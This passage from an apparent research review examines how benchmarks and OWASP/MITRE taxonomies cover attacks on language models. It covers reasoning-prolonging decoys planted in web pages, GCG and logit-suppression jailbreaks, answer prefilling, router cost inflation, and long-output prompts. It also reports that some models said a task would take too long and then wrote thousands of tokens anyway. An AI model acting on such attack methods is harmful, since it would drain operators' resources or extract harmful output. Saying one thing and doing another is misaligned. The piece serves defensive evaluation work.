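Existing benchmarks may also influence which attacks researchers study. Someone with a new jailbreak can compare it with earlier ones on AdvBench, while someone with a new way to prolong reasoning has to build a test first. However, the share of attacks that aim to bypass safety rules fell from 92% to 74% between late 2023 and early 2026, mostly because research on agents grew.

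### What a success rate leaves out

According to Iyer and colleagues, all six benchmarks score the content of a model's output, and none measures tokens, time or money. An OverThink decoy can increase a model's reasoning up to 46-fold while leaving its answer correct and harmless, so a judge that looks for harmful content would record the attack as a failure.

A success rate can account for reasoning length with a threshold. BadThink did this by counting the runs in which the trace more than doubled in length. A threshold hides the size of the effect, since a trace that grows 2.1-fold counts the same as one that grows 46-fold. It would still expose the attack, and commercial services already report the token counts it requires. The choice of measure therefore explains why existing benchmarks miss these attacks, but not why their maintainers haven't added token counts.

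It also can't explain the gaps on the output plane. Researchers measure attacks that force a format or prefill an answer with ordinary success rates, often on AdvBench requests.

### New mechanisms in old categories

When a list groups attacks by their effect, a new way of running up costs looks like a known risk. OWASP already had a category for excessive consumption when OverThink appeared, so it did not need to add one.

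This happens even in the audit's own grid, although its columns separate attacks by method. Iyer and colleagues put OverThink and ThinkTrap in the same category, attacks that cause overlong reasoning, and place it in the "instructions" column. The attacker sends ThinkTrap's prompts directly, but OverThink's decoys arrive in a web page or file, which the researchers themselves define as indirect injection. A reviewer who took test cases from that cell might test the chat window thoroughly without ever planting a decoy in a web page.

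Sorting attacks by effect can't fully explain the delay, because MITRE's catalogue describes attackers' techniques and still took more than a year to mention reasoning. Sorting by effect has a practical advantage, since an operator who knows only an attack's effect can set a token limit.

### Twenty-nine names for one attack

GCG, a white-box attack that adds a computed string to a prompt, appears under 29 different names in 376 papers. AutoDAN appears under 11 names in 259 papers. To merge the duplicates, Iyer and colleagues had to group names by hand into more than 50 sets, and 60 of their categories still contained at least ten distinct techniques each. The largest category, for altered images, contained 126.

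Research on reasoning budgets also lacks consistent terminology. Researchers write about overthinking, infinite thinking, slowdown, nerd sniping and slow denial of service. "Overflow" has two meanings. Cui and Zuo use it for reasoning that spills into the answer field, while the BenchOverflow benchmark uses it for any excessively long output. Someone who searches for only one term can easily miss much of the relevant work or find papers on a different problem.

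GCG is the best evidence against the explanation that inconsistent names keep attacks out of benchmarks. It has more names than any other attack in the collection, yet HarmBench tests three versions of it, and AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT all include it. Inconsistent names do make it harder to count attacks and compare results, and they could matter more for an obscure attack than for a famous one like GCG.

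### Votes, incidents and OWASP's ranking

List-makers may also be waiting for attacks to cause harm in public. OWASP says it used research on thousands of real incidents to inform its 2026 list. According to ReversingLabs, a software-security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 contained enough detail to sort.

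ReversingLabs and Invicti report that the practitioners' vote made up three quarters of the ranking and the incidents one quarter. Earlier editions relied on judgement alone. A quarter of the weight is enough to change a risk's rank when the vote and the incident record differ widely. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that the list is a product of consensus, and that one noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

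Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's top ten, though it would have missed the list on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer succeed and reach a public database. This is plausible, but the incident count alone can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if criminals rarely tried the attack.

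The reported weights also can't apply to simple ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, so its weighted rank would be at least

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5.$$

Invicti writes that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which finished second. If it was second on both, its weighted rank would be 2, which would have put it first. OWASP presumably combined scores finer than ranks, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote.

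Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth to sixth, but none of these accounts gives its number of incidents, so it is unclear whether the incident record raised or lowered its rank. Cost attacks are probably underreported because the victim may see only a large bill, and because vulnerability databases mainly record faults in particular products. A puzzle that causes 20,000 tokens of reasoning exploits no such fault.

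### Where logit suppression belongs

The five explanations work less well for VulMine, which obtains harmful answers by changing a model's token scores. Iyer and colleagues call this attack logit suppression. It has at least three plausible labels, and each suggests a different defence:

- *Jailbreak* describes the result, a harmful answer from a model that should refuse. The matching defence is to train the model to recover after a forced opening.
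- *Decoding attack* describes the point of intervention, the choice of each token. A provider can respond by restricting who may change the scores or block tokens.
- *Attack on model internals* is the label in the audit's grid. It groups the attack with methods that alter a model's internal state, and suggests protecting access to the model itself.

"Decoding attack" is the most useful of the three labels for a defender. It also covers output schemas that block a refusal, which need no access to the model's internals. But the result is still a jailbreak, and a reviewer who counts harmful answers should include it. A list can record both facts if it lists the aim and the point of intervention separately. The grid has two dimensions for this purpose, but its last column is too broad because it also includes, for example, attacks that reveal training data.

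None of the six benchmarks tests logit suppression, even though VulMine outperformed GCG on AdvBench's requests. Iyer and colleagues write that prompt-based benchmarks can't provide the white-box access such attacks need. But GCG also requires the model's weights, and four of the six benchmarks include it.

The difference is probably in how each attack reaches the model. GCG produces a string that anyone can paste into a prompt, so a benchmark can store it and send it to many models. Logit suppression requires control of the serving software while the model generates text. The six benchmarks deliver their attacks as content for the model to read, so they cannot include attacks that change token scores, impose a schema or prefill the answer. This would explain the gaps on the output plane better than any of the five explanations.

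### The case for coarse and stable lists

A list that changes slowly can still be useful. A company that writes "tested against the OWASP Top 10" into a contract needs the categories to mean the same thing next year, and auditors need to agree on where an attack belongs. In the audit, two experts independently classified 115 attacks, and Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 that Gemini had sorted. Agreement fell as the categories became finer.

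| Level of detail | Experts agreed | Gemini and Claude agreed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 507 categories | 70.4% | 63.0% |
| 24 cells | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| 4 rows | – | 94.5% |

With fewer boxes to choose from, people also agree more often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For the experts, kappa rose from 0.70 with 507 categories to 0.84 with 24 cells, so luck accounts for little of the improvement. Service disruption was one of the hardest areas. The experts chose different cells for four of its 15 attacks.

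Every change to a list also affects the documents that refer to it. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 edition maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks and specifies the version of each, so that the references stay accurate when a framework changes.

The strongest support for coarse categories is OWASP's general advice to assume that attackers will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. An operator can cap spending or restrict an agent's permissions without knowing which trick an attacker will use.

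A broad category such as "unbounded consumption" is useful for choosing defences but not for testing them. A spending cap may hold against a flood of requests and still let one poisoned page use up the day's allowance. A reviewer needs a test with a poisoned page to find this out, but the category name doesn't specify one. A sensible compromise is to keep the main categories stable and publish a list of test cases under each, which maintainers can extend whenever a new method appears. Experts may still disagree about which category a test belongs in, but that does little harm if somebody runs it.

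### BenchOverflow as a counterexample

None of the six benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues audited evaluates service disruption, but their claim that it lacks any standardised evaluation is too strong. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, is a benchmark for excessively long output. Iyer and colleagues cite it, but only as evidence that such attacks work. Under their rule, a benchmark devoted to one kind of attack fully covers its cell, so including BenchOverflow would raise the number of covered cells from six to seven, or 29% of the total.

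BenchOverflow contains nine kinds of ordinary-language request that tend to produce very long output, such as asking for more than a thousand trivia questions or the full text of an old book. Feiglin and colleagues ran 100 prompts of each kind four times on nine models, with a limit of 5,000 tokens. They compared the results with those from 100 normal requests taken from a public collection of conversations. The main measure is the share of outputs that exceed 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 tokens.

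All nine models wrote more in response to these prompts than to normal ones. Outputs reached the limit most often when the prompt demanded a fixed, very large number of items or words, or requested text that breaks up into many tokens. A refusal didn't always keep the output short. Some models apologised, said the task would take too long, offered a short version, and then wrote several thousand tokens.

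Feiglin and colleagues also tested a simple defence, a sentence asking the model to be concise. It shortened most attack outputs but also affected honest users. The table shows its effect on normal requests, with another model judging whether each answer was complete and correct.

| Model | Average tokens, normal | With reminder | Fully answered, normal | With reminder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
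| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 1,365 | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 | 112 | 90.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 51 | 93.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,301 | 152 | 85.8% | 45.5% |

Most of the lost answers became partial rather than useless. An operator could try the reminder on GPT-5, where it had no measurable downside, but it would be a poor default for the other three models.

BenchOverflow covers only a small part of what reasoning-budget attacks do. Its prompts are explicit requests for long answers, whereas a ReasoningBomb puzzle can have a short answer that takes long reasoning to find. BenchOverflow also doesn't include planted content or agents. Its 5,000-token limit is too low for reasoning models, because an ordinary competition problem and a successful attack could both reach it and look the same.

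The smaller test suite in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) is another partial exception. It has 17 probes covering five of OWASP's risks, and three of the probes test for unbounded consumption. One requests too many tokens, another requests a model that the application shouldn't offer, and the third sends ten requests within a second. A filter that blocks suspicious phrases stopped none of these problems, while limits on tokens, models and request rates stopped them all.

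Maiorano's main targets were small programs that imitate a model, so the suite can check whether limits exist but can't measure reasoning. The limit on request rates also produced a misleading result. It appeared to prevent leaks of secrets, but only because it stopped the test before the step that would have exposed them.

### What a service-disruption benchmark has to record

Iyer and colleagues list five measurements that a benchmark for these attacks needs. BenchOverflow supplies only part of the list.

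| Measurement | What it shows | In BenchOverflow |
|---|---|---|
| Token amplification | How much extra the model generates | Token counts for attack and normal prompts |
| Delay relative to normal | How much longer the user waits | No |
| Cost under attack | What the operator pays | No |
| Correctness of the answer | Whether the attack also damages the result | Only for normal prompts, when testing the reminder |
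| Throughput under attack | How many requests the system can still serve | No |

The benchmark also has to state how many requests the attacker can send per minute and how much capacity the defender has. Without these figures, nobody can apply a result such as ThinkTrap's to another server.

Iyer and colleagues call for three groups of test cases: attacks that prolong computation, attacks that make the model perform worse, as CatAttack does with irrelevant sentences, and attacks that increase costs, for instance through tool calls that trigger more tool calls. For agents, the measurements should cover the whole task. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can lead to dozens or hundreds of operations.

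Counting tokens isn't enough to measure cost, because an attacker can also raise the price of each token. Some applications use a router, a program that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shafran and colleagues in which adding a short string to questions made open-source routers send the expensive model 88% to 100% of those that would normally go to the cheap one. On the commercial service OpenRouter, costs rose by up to eight times.
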